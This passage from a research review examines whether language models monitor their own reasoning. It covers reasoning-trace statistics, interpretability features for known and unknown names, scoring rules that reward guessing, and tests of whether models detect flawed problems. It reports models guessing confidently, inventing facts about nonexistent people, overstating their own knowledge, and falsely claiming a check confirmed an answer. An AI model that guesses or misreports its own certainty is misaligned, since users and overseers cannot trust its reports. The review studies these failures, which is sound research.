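| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Going back to revise | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Models monitored their work more than people did when they got the answer right, but less when they got it wrong. The share of models' reasoning spent checking steps was 71% lower in wrong attempts than in right ones, and the share spent judging progress was 44% lower. People who were failing tended to talk more about their own limits, for example by saying they weren't good at this type of problem, and their reasoning became much less coherent. Models' reasoning was almost as coherent when it led to a wrong answer as when it led to a right one, so readers get less warning of a mistake.

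Too little checking may cause wrong answers, but causation could also run the other way, since a confused attempt may contain little to check. Problems without a clear method or a single answer provide more revealing evidence. People talked more about their goals and limits on these problems than on well-defined ones, while models did so less and also checked less. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check from training on problems with verifiable answers. If so, their monitoring is weakest on the unfamiliar problems where they most need it, as the training-bound reading of the deliberation hypothesis predicts.

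Li and colleagues also found that successful attempts usually began by picking out the relevant features of a problem, whereas models most often started by building a solution. When models were given a plan based on successful attempts, the five strongest gained 9.7 percentage points on the vaguer problems, while the five weakest lost accuracy overall. The stronger models could evidently do more than they did unprompted. However, vague problems have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 graded the replies against an answer written by another model.

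Reflective language in a chain of thought is also an unreliable sign that a model is monitoring its own reasoning. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), reflective passages often change a model's confidence very little, and DeepSeek-R1 can't determine how long its own reasoning is.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

The evidence of monitoring inside models is better. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small open models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then broke the models' internal activity into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude.

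Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name, so the model had something more general than a list of famous athletes.

These features also influence what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, Gemma refused to answer almost every question in their sample, and even refused one about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, Gemma invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature seems to work by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which makes it harder for those layers to retrieve facts associated with the name.

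Another feature, active in text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, helped predict mistakes before the model answered. In about 73% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the feature was stronger before the wrong one, whereas chance would give 50%. But Gemma used such signals poorly. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

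Ferrando and colleagues warn that these signals may be specific to recalling facts. Recognising an unfamiliar name is also easier than recognising that a familiar method doesn't apply. In the rectangle question, every word and number is familiar, but the combination is impossible.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

A model may have an internal signal that a problem does not fit what it knows and still answer, because developers reward answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests train the models to guess when they are unsure.

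Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is more than zero whenever

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers cost nothing, c is 0, and any chance of being right makes a guess better than abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, answering pays only above 75% confidence. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the confidence threshold t in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

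This explanation is a serious alternative to the deliberation hypothesis, because it predicts confident wrong answers even from a model that monitors itself perfectly. It also applies to flawed problems. If every problem in training has an answer, a model is never rewarded for saying that a problem has none, and it may learn to repair or ignore whatever looks wrong. Fable 5.1's reply about the beam fits this explanation well.

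But the explanation can't account for Sonnet 5's claim that the gauge confirmed its answer, which was a mistake in reasoning. Weatherhead and colleagues add that rewarding "I don't know" might just stop models from trying. A model that declined to write a test question would break no rule, but it would fail to use what it knows about the existing questions to write a new one.

### Is the monitor missing or ignored?

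A model that doesn't flag a flaw may be unable to detect it, or may detect it but have been trained to ignore it. One way to investigate is to change the answers the model can give. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with a reply form that offered "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows results on 30 problems of each kind for the three models that completed both versions of the test.

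| Model | Impossible problems rejected, old form | New form | Sound problems solved, old form | New form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Opus 5 | 12 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 29 | 25 |

Opus 4.8 now rejected every impossible problem but only 2 of the 30 sound ones. A model without a monitor could reject more impossible problems only by rejecting more problems of every kind. Opus 4.8 can therefore detect these flaws, although looking for them seems to have made it somewhat less accurate on sound problems. The gain for Opus 5 is harder to interpret, because the model had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs with the old form. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results vary that much.

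These results don't prove that Opus 4.8 had noticed the flaws and ignored them. Most of its earlier misses never mentioned the flaws, so the new form may have started a check that otherwise wouldn't have run, as the trigger reading would predict.

Researchers could distinguish the two by looking inside an open model, as Ferrando and colleagues did. They would give it pairs of problems, one sound and one impossible, with an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention flaws, and look for internal activity that differs between them. They would have to test this signal on kinds of flaw they hadn't used to find it, because it might reflect only a quirk of wording. If the signal is present while the model reports "solved", and strengthening it makes the model flag the flaw, the model has a working monitor that normally doesn't change its answer. If the signal appears only when the prompt mentions flaws,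 the monitor is idle until prompted. If it never appears, the monitor is probably missing, though the researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

Finding that a model ignores a signal that a problem is flawed wouldn't show that scoring is the cause. To test that, researchers could train two copies of the same base model on the same problems, with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers for only one of them. If Kalai and colleagues are right, both copies should keep the signal, but the penalised copy should act on it much more often, even for kinds of flaw that never appeared in its training. If the penalised copy instead rejects sound and impossible problems alike, it has only learned to be cautious.
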